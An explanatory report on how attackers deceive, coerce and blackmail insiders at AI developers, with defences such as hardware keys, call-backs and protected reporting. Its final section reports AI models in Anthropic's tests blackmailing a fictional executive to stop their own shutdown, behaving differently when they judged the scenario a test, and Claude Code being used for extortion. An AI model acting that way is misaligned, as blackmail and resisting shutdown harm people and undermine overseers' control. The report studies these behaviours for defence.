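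Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio on YouTube. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that they had prerecorded the whole meeting, so the employee never had a real exchange with anyone in it. They gave him instructions, made an excuse to end the call and continued by instant message. An unexpected question might have exposed the fraud, but junior staff don't often interrupt a chief financial officer. The supposed secrecy also gave him a reason not to ask a colleague.

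Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), and stressed that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. He thinks such frauds are more common than people realise. Hong Kong's police recorded only three cases involving deepfakes between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, including Arup's. Another was a similar video call that cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. Companies have good reason to keep such losses quiet, so the true number could be higher. But the attackers at Twitter, and at Clorox by its own account, needed little more than phone calls.

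### The xz Utils backdoor

A stranger spent more than two years earning the trust of Lasse Collin, the unpaid volunteer who had maintained xz Utils for years. xz Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers. Collin decided which changes went into the software and published each new version, so anyone who shared that power could put code on a very large number of machines.

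In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan later gained the right to change the code directly and to publish new versions.

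In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a step needed to activate it was in the packaged download but not in the public code repository, where other programmers were more likely to look. On affected machines, the holder of a particular cryptographic key could have run commands through the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why some logins took about half a second longer than they should. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions most servers run.

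Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or proved that the same people ran the accounts that pressured Collin. If they did, the attackers made his workload feel unbearable and then offered to help with it. The approach resembles Kuo's patient work on Fondren and Bergersen, except that Collin never knew he was compromising anything. Checking Jia Tan's identity might not have helped much, because open-source projects commonly accept work from people who use pseudonyms, and Jia Tan's work was good for two years. Routinely comparing each packaged download with the public code would have had a better chance of exposing the backdoor.

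AI developers depend on a great deal of software that small groups of volunteers maintain. An attacker could gain access to such a project by doing reliable work until an overstretched maintainer is glad to hand over the approvals. A contractor or new colleague could do the same with an overstretched engineer inside a company.

### North Korean workers and their American hosts

The North Korean workers who used stolen identities deceived employers before getting any access. Once a company believed it had hired an American, it gave the worker an account and a laptop as a matter of routine.

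The scheme needed people in the United States to run the laptop farms. Christina Chapman kept one at her home in Arizona, which made the workers' connections appear to come from an American address. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there. When a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, the Justice Department said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

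Chapman was one of many hosts. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. It also described a case in which someone overseas used such a job to access files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In November 2025 it announced five more guilty pleas in schemes that had affected more than 136 American companies. Two of the hosts had taken employers' drug tests in place of the workers.

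Many of the workers did their jobs, but some also stole from their employers. In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years. The money came from salaries and from extortion, in which some workers took source code or other sensitive information and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had done this after employers discovered them. Dismissal leaves the stolen data as the worker's only remaining source of income. An employer that discovers such a worker should therefore cut off the accounts before confronting the person, and work out what has already been copied.

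These totals cover only the schemes that investigators found. They count companies affected rather than secrets lost, so they are better evidence that ordinary hiring checks fail than of how much harm resulted.

### What phishing training achieves

Many companies respond to deception by training their staff, commonly by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. The best evidence on whether this works is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

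The trial covered 19,789 employees, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly equal size. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, and each came in a general version and a version about the email that had just fooled them.

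Training reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the emails and other factors, trained employees were 9.5% less likely to click. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Every employee also had to take a separate security course each year, and those who had just completed it did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

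Training that cuts each person's chance of clicking by 9.5% does very little against an attacker who needs only one victim. If 100 people receive an email and each independently has a 2% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Cutting each person's chance to 1.81% lowers this to about 84%.

The training had little effect partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In contrast, each additional static page of tips that someone completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing later. Selection could also explain this, because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several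 lessons.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that optional training after a click did not help and may have made people more susceptible. The paper suggests that some employees may have misread the training page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack. A later, smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, the trained employees did no better than colleagues who had only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again, so most of the benefit may have come from the reminder.

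The San Diego trial provides limited evidence because it covered one organisation and counted clicks, and not everyone who clicks goes on to type in a password. It didn't measure whether training made people report suspicious emails sooner, which could matter more, because one early report can let a security team delete a message from everyone else's inbox. It also tested only emails, and a help-desk agent dealing with an insistent caller is in a different position. The trial doesn't rule out that intensive training for a small group of agents would work better than a web page sent to 20,000 people, but it gives no reason to expect that.

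### Logins that resist a fake page

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protections, such as hardware keys. These work because the employee no longer has to recognise a fake page. Passwords and one-time codes lack this protection, because a criminal who gets an employee to enter both on a fake page can enter them on the real one a few seconds later.

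A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or is held against a phone. When an employee registers it with a website, it creates two linked numbers for that site alone. The employee keeps one, the private key, and the website keeps the other, the public key, which can't be used to log in. A passkey works the same way, but the private key is stored on the phone or computer itself, or in a password manager.

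At each login, the website sends a new random number. The browser passes it to the device, along with the address of the site the browser is actually connected to. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it finds one, and the employee confirms with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, it uses the key to sign the random number. The website checks the signature against the public key and lets the employee in.

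The process fails on a fake page, however convincing it looks, because the browser gives the device the page's real address and the device has no key for that address. The criminal can fetch a random number from the real website and pass it along, but the signed response also identifies the address, and the real website would reject a response made for another site. There is also no code that the employee could be talked into reading out over the phone. Password managers give some of the same protection by filling in a password only on the right site, but a determined or hurried user can still copy the password out by hand.

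Hardware keys protect little beyond the login. Malware on the employee's computer can still steal the session token after a genuine login, and a caller can persuade someone to install remote-control software. Hardware keys would not have stopped the payments at Arup, because the employee made them with his own access. They also help little if the website accepts a weaker login method, because an attacker will use that one instead.

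Account recovery, including help-desk resets, is often weaker than normal sign-in. Passkeys that synchronise between devices may be only as safe as the recovery process for the cloud account that stores them.

### Checking who is asking

After Scattered Spider members broke into Transport for London in 2024, the transport body made all 28,000 of its employees come to an office to reset their passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Two Scattered Spider hackers plead guilty over Transport for London cyberattack* (2026). Resetting passwords in person is slow and expensive, but it lets staff compare a face with an identity document, which they can't do over the phone. An AI developer could require in-person resets for the much smaller number of people who can reach model weights or grant access to others. It could also give each of them a second hardware key in advance, so that losing one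 wouldn't mean calling the help desk. For everyone else, it could delay resets and notify the employee and their manager, which would give the account's real owner time to object.

A call-back check takes less effort. The employee ends the conversation and rings the person on the number in the company directory, not one given by the caller or the message, because the attacker controls both. Hong Kong's police give the public similar advice about requests for money by video. They also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head or answer test questions. These tests could have exposed a recording like the one used against Arup but may fail against a live imitation, whereas a call to the real chief financial officer doesn't depend on how good the fake is.

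Call-backs can also fail if an attacker has taken over the colleague's phone number or changed the directory entry. Probably more often, the employee doesn't call because it feels like an accusation. A rule that applies to everyone makes the call less awkward, especially if executives thank people for following it. The support for call-backs comes from working out how frauds like Arup's could have failed, which is weaker evidence than a trial of the practice. But the check takes a few minutes, and employers can easily limit it to requests that would move money, reset a login or widen someone's access.

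Employers need a comparable check at hiring. An ordinary background check confirms that a named person exists and has a clean record, so an applicant using a stolen identity can pass if the real owner's record is clean. The employer also has to establish that the applicant is the person named. It can compare the applicant's face with an identity document, confirm that the same person appears at each interview and on the first day, and hand over the laptop in person. If it has to post the laptop, it should ask about any request to send it somewhere other than the address on the applicant's documents.

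Meeting the new employee in person is the strongest of these checks, but the substitutes at the drug tests show that a local accomplice can attend instead if nobody compares the visitor with the person from the interviews. The comparison is also worth repeating after hiring, since the person who collects the laptop may not be the one who uses it.

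## Coercion, blackmail and false claims of extortion

Checking who is making a request does not help when an employee knows the request is wrong but is too frightened to refuse. Threats against insiders follow four patterns. An attacker may have real leverage, such as a hostage or a damaging secret, or may falsely claim to have it. An attacker may also threaten violence or dismissal until an employee gives up a login, or demand a ransom to hide another aim. A false claim of leverage or a ransom demand that hides another aim is a pretext, and it can mislead the security team as well as the employee.

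### Real leverage

On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men took two families hostage in Northern Ireland to force two Northern Bank employees to help rob the bank. RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery* describes how they did it. Three masked men went to the home of Chris Ward, on the edge of Belfast. Two others, posing as police officers, got into the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, by pretending to bring bad news about a car accident. On Monday both employees worked normally in the bank's cash centre, as the gang had instructed. At six in the evening, Ward carried a bag holding about £1 million out of the building and handed it to a man in the street, which police believe was a trial run. An hour later a van collected crates of banknotes from the loading bay, then returned for more. Nobody raised the alarm until nearly midnight, by which time the gang had £26.5 million.

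The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which the British and Irish governments had set up to report on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible. The IRA denied it. The crime was what police call a tiger kidnapping, in which kidnappers hold a hostage and demand that someone else commit a crime for them.

The Independent describes Ward and McMullan as the key-holders for the bank's vault. Two-person control makes coercing one person less useful, but this gang was prepared to coerce two. The gang still had to plan a second kidnapping, which involved more people and more chances for something to go wrong.

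Police arrested Ward in November 2005, and prosecutors called him the gang's "inside man". According to The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*, a vital part of their case was that he had helped bring about a late change to the staff roster. The prosecution later accepted that managers had made the change by chance. It offered no further evidence, and the judge acquitted him in October 2008, almost three years after the first charges. The police had reason to ask questions, because a coerced employee and a willing accomplice do the same things in the bank. But the commission had already written that other bank staff feared a similar attack on their families, and those staff could now see that someone who obeyed kidnappers might also be prosecuted.

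Compromising material gives an attacker a less conspicuous way to coerce someone. *Sexual Behavior and Security Risk* (Heuer 1996), a report for the CIA, describes Master Sergeant Roy Rhodes, who worked in the motor pool of the American embassy in Moscow. In 1952 he spent one night with a Soviet woman. Several weeks later the KGB told him that she was pregnant and that he would not get an exit visa unless he cooperated. Rhodes had no easy way to find out whether she was pregnant. Heuer adds that in some other cases the intelligence service had staged the whole encounter.

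Debt can give a creditor a similar hold. A hostile state can also threaten relatives who live on its territory, which human rights groups call coercion by proxy. Confessing can end blackmail over an embarrassing secret, but it doesn't protect an employee's parents from a foreign security service. If an employer holds relatives abroad against its staff, they also have a reason not to report such threats.

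### Invented leverage

Since about 2018, criminals have sent huge numbers of emails claiming to have used the recipient's webcam to film them watching pornography. There is usually no film. The sender often quotes one of the recipient's real passwords, typically taken from an old data breach, to make the claim believable. This bluff sextortion works on people who find the accusation plausible or can't bear the thought of colleagues hearing it.

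In a virtual kidnapping, the caller claims to hold a relative who is in fact safe. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona answered her phone in January 2023 and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying. A man demanded $1 million, then lowered it to $50,000. DeStefano later told a US Senate subcommittee that other mothers with her had called the emergency services and her husband, and that within minutes they established that her daughter was safe. She believed the caller had copied the girl's voice with AI, though nobody has confirmed it. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs from social media to use as false proof that they held someone.

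"Digital arrest" is a fraud, especially common in India, in which callers pose as police or other officials. Indian law does not provide for digital arrest. In 2024, scammers told S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of a large textile company, that he was a suspect in a money-laundering case. They kept him on a video call for two days, forbade him to tell anyone and staged a Supreme Court hearing with an impostor as chief justice. He transferred 70 million rupees (about $830,000).

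The criminals behind these frauds usually want money, but callers who can make an experienced businessman transfer that much could also ask an engineer for a login code. A single call to the daughter, or to a real police station, would expose the lie, so the callers work hard to prevent it.

### Threats made to get a login

Octo Tempest is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that overlaps with Scattered Spider. In October 2023 the company reported that the group, "in rare instances", phoned and texted particular employees and used physical threats to make them share their company logins. The callers mentioned personal details such as home addresses and the names of relatives. Such details make a caller seem able to carry out a threat, even though they are often for sale.

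Microsoft does not say how many employees the group threatened or how many gave in. It reports that, after breaking in, the group also used workplace programs such as Slack and Teams to threaten people and taunt the staff trying to remove it. Microsoft therefore advises defenders to communicate through a separate channel that the intruders can't reach.

Later reports suggest that violence is still part of this criminal scene. In July 2025 the FBI warned that some members of The Com, a loose online network with ties to Scattered Spider, offered violence for hire, including shootings and kidnappings. In February 2026 Krebs reported that Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, the group that posted the CrowdStrike screenshots, had threatened executives and their families and sent armed police to their homes by making false emergency calls. The group did this to make companies pay for stolen data, so the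 report is only indirect evidence about threats made to obtain a login.

Only an employer can dismiss someone, so an outsider who threatens dismissal has to pose as a manager or as human resources. The text messages in Tyler Buchanan's scheme used a milder version, warning employees that the company was about to deactivate their accounts. Calling the real manager would expose this kind of threat, but it wouldn't help against a caller who admits to being a criminal and recites the employee's address. Hardware keys wouldn't stop such a caller either, because a frightened employee can log in with the real key and then do what the caller wants.

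### A ransom demand that hides another aim

In June 2017, computers across Ukraine began displaying a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The malware, now known as NotPetya, had entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread to multinational firms, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers could not have restored the files of a victim who paid, because the identification code on each screen was random and had no connection to the key that encrypted the files.

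The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Posing as a criminal gang gave the attackers a way to deny responsibility, and some victims wasted time and money on the ransom.

NotPetya is an example only of using a ransom demand to hide another aim. The attackers got in through a software update, and there is no sign that they coerced an insider. But someone who did coerce an insider could use the same disguise. A blackmailer who wants a login might first demand more money than an engineer has, then offer to accept the login instead. A security team that hears of such a demand should ask what else the attacker has requested, and should check the engineer's accounts even if the attacker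 has mentioned only money.

### Why people give in

Most of these methods stop the target from talking to anyone else. Fear makes the target focus only on the immediate threat. Shame makes the target want to hide the problem from people who could help, such as a spouse or a manager. The men who called Oswal isolated him by forbidding him to tell anyone. DeStefano was lucky that people around her could make calls while she kept the man talking. A short deadline has much the same effect as isolation, because an employee with 20 minutes to respond may spend all of them deciding whether to obey.

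The first concession gives the blackmailer real leverage, even if the original threat was a bluff. Suppose an engineer believes a threat to release a webcam video that doesn't exist and gives up one password. The engineer has now committed a serious security breach, which the blackmailer can threaten to report. Heuer describes intelligence services drawing in their targets in the same gradual way.

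These explanations come from individual cases, and cases where the target gave in are more likely to attract attention. The explanations fit the methods well, but they can't show which pressure matters most or how many people would resist.

### An illustrative model of refusal

A simple model helps to show why an employee might comply and what an employer could change. It compares two expected costs:

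- The cost of refusing is *qH*, where *q* is the chance that the attacker carries out the threat and *H* is the harm if they do.
- The cost of complying is *dP*, where *d* is the chance that the employer or the police discover what the employee did and *P* is the penalty.

As an invented example, suppose that *H* and *P* are both 100, *q* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2. The expected loss is 30 from refusing and 20 from complying, so an employee who considers only these losses gives in. If protected reporting lets the employer and the police step in early, it might cut *q* to 0.1. The expected loss from refusing would then fall to 10, making refusal the better choice. Reporting changes the decision only if it brings *q* below *dP*/*H*, which is 0.2 here.

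| Situation | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| One demand, no protected reporting | 30 | 20 |
| Protected reporting cuts *q* to 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Two demands, no protected reporting | 30 | 36 |
| Hostage, with *H* at 10,000 and *q* cut to 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 |

The basic model leaves out repeated demands. If the attacker comes back once and each act of compliance carries an independent 20% risk of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is enough to make complying worse than refusing. This gives blackmailers a good reason to promise that there will be only one request, and employers a good reason to tell staff that such promises are worthless.

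A reporting policy alone can't deal with the hostage case. When a child's life is at stake, no realistic change to *q* or *P* will make refusal look sensible, and few people would want it to. The employer therefore has to arrange its systems so that the employee's cooperation isn't enough to give an attacker access.

An employer could instead double the penalty, *P*, which would raise the loss from complying with a single demand to 40 and might stop some people from giving in. It would also strengthen the attacker's hold on those who already have, because the attacker can threaten them with that penalty after the first concession.

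The model also leaves out the harm to everyone else, which at an AI developer could be far larger than *H* or *P*. It assumes that the attacker keeps their word once the employee complies, and that reporting never makes the threat worse, although kidnappers may be watching for signs that the employee has called the police. It also assumes that the employee weighs the consequences, which a frightened person may not do. *q* is only what the employee believes, and in a bluff the true value is close to zero, so a quick check by someone else could change the employee's decision without any change in policy.

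### How common coercion is

Coercion appears to be rare among known insiders. It played a part in the spying of about 5% of the spies in Herbig's study, and Microsoft says Octo Tempest rarely uses threats to get logins. Members of the public face threats much more often. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 86,000 complaints of extortion in 2024, though most of these concerned money.

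All these numbers exclude many people who told nobody about a threat, whether they gave in or ignored it. The best-studied question is whether foreign governments blackmailed gay employees of the US government into spying. American officials assumed for decades that this would happen.

### Blackmail and security clearances

In December 1950 a Senate committee led by Clyde Hoey concluded that gay people were "security risks in positions of public trust" (Adkins, 2016, *These People Are Frightened to Death*). The committee's main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence chief who had sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. TIME's *Object Lesson* repeats the story that Russian agents trapped Redl and threatened to expose him as gay. Later historians have doubted this story, partly because he took a great deal of money.

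From the late 1940s through the 1960s, the US government dismissed thousands of gay employees or forced them to resign, according to the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach. Some worked for the Post Office or the Department of Agriculture, where few employees had access to secrets.

*Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a report for PERSEREC, used the centre's records on 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945. The records identified six of them as gay. Five had volunteered to spy, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the sixth. Like the other spies, they were motivated mainly by money and resentment. Sarbin concluded that none of the six had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed he had been.

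Heuer uses the same records to list Americans whom foreign services did recruit through sex. They include Rhodes; Irving Scarbeck, a diplomat in Warsaw; and Clayton Lonetree, a Marine in Moscow. All three had affairs with women, so a rule against employing gay people would not have excluded them.

Some evidence points the other way. A CIA paper describes how the KGB recruited John Vassall, a gay man who worked at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s, through what it calls homosexual compromise, and says that Soviet recruitments of this kind had hit British security hard. The paper also includes Raymond DeChamplain, the American who said that Soviet agents had blackmailed him. Investigators arrested DeChamplain, an Air Force sergeant in Bangkok, in 1971 as he was about to hand over secret documents. Sarbin gives more weight to his heavy debts, the $3,800 he received and the fact that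 he approached the Soviets himself, four years after meeting one of their agents. DeChamplain also had an obvious reason to claim coercion after his arrest, so his statement doesn't prove that he was blackmailed.

Sarbin's sample is too small to show that such blackmail never worked, and it includes only known spies. Six of the 117 spies, about 5%, were gay, which is close to the 3% to 5% of men whom Sarbin cites as exclusively gay. But that comparison is weak, because the government kept many gay people out of sensitive jobs and others hid their orientation. The study does undermine the official claim. Thousands of people lost their jobs under the policy, so officials should have been able to cite clearer cases than that of a colonel who died in 1913.

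Sarbin also argued that officials had misidentified the source of the danger. "Having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable", he told the Los Angeles Times (1989), whatever the secret is. An employer that would fire someone over a secret gives a blackmailer leverage. In Vassall's case the state did so, because sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. DeChamplain's coworkers knew that he was gay but hadn't told his commanding officer. Because the Air Force expelled gay people, a threat to tell the commander could still have frightened him.

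Sarbin describes a case in which the target of blackmail removed the leverage herself. Foreign agents threatened to expose a woman as a lesbian unless she spied for them. She refused and reported them to the authorities, revealing her secret in the process. Sarbin heard the story from the director of the Defense Investigative Service and calls it an anecdote. He does not say what happened to her career, which another employee in her position would most want to know.

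For years the clearance system made it difficult for gay applicants to be open about their sexuality. One applicant, Mr Wentworth, had publicly acknowledged that he was gay, but an examiner still found him open to coercion, partly because he denied a particular relationship and partly because the examiner believed that gay people as a class could be blackmailed. The Defense Department later required gay applicants to tell their family and coworkers, according to GAO's *Security Clearances* (1995), a review by Congress's auditors. Forced disclosure removes one form of blackmail, but it also exposes the employee to much of the harm a blackmailer could threaten.

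The auditors found no case since 1991 in which an agency had denied or revoked a clearance over sexual orientation. They judged that agencies had made eight earlier revocations because employees concealed their orientation, although some of those cases also involved relationships with foreigners, medical problems or crimes. Later in 1995, President Clinton ordered agencies not to infer a security risk from sexual orientation alone.

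### Reporting a threat without losing the job

An AI developer can apply Sarbin's argument to debts, affairs, drug use and anything else its staff might hide. It can promise that an employee who reports a threat will not automatically lose their job over the secret behind it. The report should go to a small team outside the employee's chain of command, and the team should tell others only what they need to know. The developer may still have to temporarily suspend the employee's access to model weights. If it keeps paying them and says in advance that it expects to restore access, the suspension will look less like a punishment.

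The promise can't be absolute, because an employer can't overlook a serious crime, protect someone from a police inquiry or accept every claim of coercion. A willing spy could invent a blackmailer after the security team starts asking questions. Timing helps to separate such claims from honest ones, because someone who reports a threat before giving up a code, or within hours of doing so, has given the company a chance to limit the damage. The promise should protect that person even if they have already made a concession, because fear of being punished for it could lead them to make another.

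Staff also need to know that they can report threats that might be false, from any source, including an AI model, since some models have attempted blackmail in tests. Nobody appears to have run a trial of how such a policy affects coercion. The evidence for it is limited to reasoning about how blackmail works and a few cases, but a confidential reporting line costs little compared with the value of what it might protect.

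### Help for threatened families

Someone whose children are in danger needs practical help as well as a promise about their job. The employer can arrange in advance who will contact the police, where the family can stay that night and who will pay for it. It can also help staff with critical access remove their home addresses from the websites that sell them, since Octo Tempest used such details in its threats. Families can agree on a private word that a relative would use in a real emergency, which makes an imitated voice less convincing.

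The employer's help should continue after the threat ends. Seven weeks after the Northern Bank robbery, the Independent Monitoring Commission wrote that the hostages' families were still suffering. An employer can do much less for relatives in another country. It can put the employee in touch with the authorities and reduce what the employee can access alone, but it can't protect a parent from that country's police.

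### Duress signals

A duress signal lets a person ask for help while appearing to obey. It is usually a second PIN that seems to work normally but silently alerts a security team, a feature burglar alarms have long offered. An AI developer could build one into its login system, so that the duress PIN opens an account with very little access and gives the security team time to respond.

The signal fails if the attacker knows about it and demands the normal PIN, or has watched the employee log in before. A terrified employee also has to remember a rarely used code and risk a relative's life by entering it. Kidnappers could work out what the employee has done from a visible response, such as police cars outside or a sudden loss of access. People also enter wrong codes by accident, and a team that receives many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

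There is little evidence that duress codes work. In 2010, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for cash machines and found that no bank had ever introduced them. An AI developer might still want a duress code so that employees can raise a silent alarm when it is safe to do so, but it shouldn't rely on one to protect model weights.

### Rehearsed responses

In February 2009 a gang in Dublin took three people hostage, including the girlfriend of Shane Travers, a 24-year-old Bank of Ireland employee. Travers carried €7.6 million out of the bank's cash centre for the gang. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following "established protocols". Staff are unlikely to follow a procedure under that kind of pressure if they have never practised it.

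A useful rehearsal is short and has the employee practise bringing in another person. For a claimed kidnapping, one person can keep the caller talking while a colleague contacts the relative on another phone. For a blackmail message, the employee can save it, stop replying and call the reporting team before deciding anything. The reporting team needs practice too, because it has to protect the employee's accounts without alerting the attacker and move its own discussion to a channel the attacker can't read.

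Employers should instruct staff to obey if they face a weapon or believe that a hostage is in danger, and to raise the alarm when it is safe. An employer has no right to demand that its staff resist an armed gang. Expecting them to resist also gives an employee who obeyed another reason to hide what happened, when the security team most needs to hear about it.

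## AI systems that deceive, pressure or blackmail people

In nearly all the cases so far, people wrote the messages, made the calls and chose whom to threaten. AI systems can now do much of this work for criminals, and in some tests have also deceived or threatened people without being told to.

### Extortion and phishing with AI tools

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. According to the report, Claude Code looked for weak points in networks, collected logins and helped decide which files to steal. It also analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

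The attacker got the logins through technical attacks and made the threats later, so this was not a case of blackmailing an insider for access. But someone blackmailing an employee would also need to search many private files for damaging material, and an AI tool can do that quickly. Anthropic concluded that, in this case, one person had done work that once needed a team.

AI can also write effective phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had an AI system research 101 volunteers online and write each of them a personal email. About 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For a generic email, the share was 12%. The AI system cost much less than the experts.

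Cloned voices are also hard to tell from real ones. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified clones as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voices were strangers', and people might do better with a close colleague's.

The 2026 figures on actual attacks are less informative. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that more than one in four organisations hit by a malicious attack in the past year said the attack was AI-driven. Those attacks cost about $1 million more on average than other malicious attacks. But victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote an email, and the one-in-four figure doesn't separate phishing or voice cloning from other uses of AI. The higher cost might also be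 due to which organisations the attackers chose.

It is therefore unclear how many more attacks succeed because of AI. AI most clearly changes how much labour an attack requires. Tai Shen Kuo spent years on two sources, and whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on the xz Utils maintainer. An AI system could, in principle, keep up hundreds of such relationships at once, although there is no public case of one doing so.

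### What persuasion experiments measure

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

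The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to international debating champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the table, a point is one step on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
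| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI model or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

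These are large differences, but persuading someone to support a policy or give away a few pence is not much like obtaining a password. The participants broke no rule by agreeing, and could lose at most the £1 they had just received. An engineer asked for a login code knows that sharing it is forbidden and could get them fired. The engineer can also end the conversation and ring the real IT department.

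The AI's advantage also seems to have depended on how much information it could present. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Facts can win an argument about policy, but a help-desk agent mainly needs to know whether the caller is an employee, and a caller who volunteers many facts might seem less believable. On the phone, the AI would also have to slow down to the speed of speech, which would limit how many claims it could make.

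More worryingly, participants were almost no better at sensing dishonesty when more of the claims were false. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again months later, but an attacker may need someone to believe a story for only a minute.

Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) had their AI system phone 240 volunteers who were playing an organisation's staff and had been given made-up confidential information. About half revealed some of it, though clearer warnings beforehand lowered the share. Real employees, who have real secrets to protect, would probably be more careful, but the experiment shows that an AI system can carry out the whole call.

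### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which AI models had the opportunity to blackmail a company executive, Kyle. Each model managed email at a fictional company, and in the main version its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that the company was changing direction, that Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

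Many of the 16 models tested, which came from several developers, wrote to Kyle threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, and it blackmailed Kyle in 9% of runs of a version adapted for it. Telling the models not to use personal matters as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

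Critics objected that the scenario, which put a threat, a secret and a deadline close together in a small set of emails, gave the models little chance of stopping the shutdown by legitimate means. A model that had learned from many stories might have just continued the plot. Anthropic accepted much of this, writing that it had deliberately limited the options and that real workplaces usually offer more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which the company also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

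These results show that models could find compromising material in ordinary email, recognise its value and write a usable threat without being asked, but the percentages don't measure how likely an AI model at work is to blackmail someone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in under 7% of those in which it treated it as a test, which complicates the claim that the models were only playing along.

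Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports no blackmail in this test by any Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, which has been public since June 2025. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse. A good score on one famous scenario is also weak evidence of how models will behave in unfamiliar ones.

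### The agent that pressed a real maintainer

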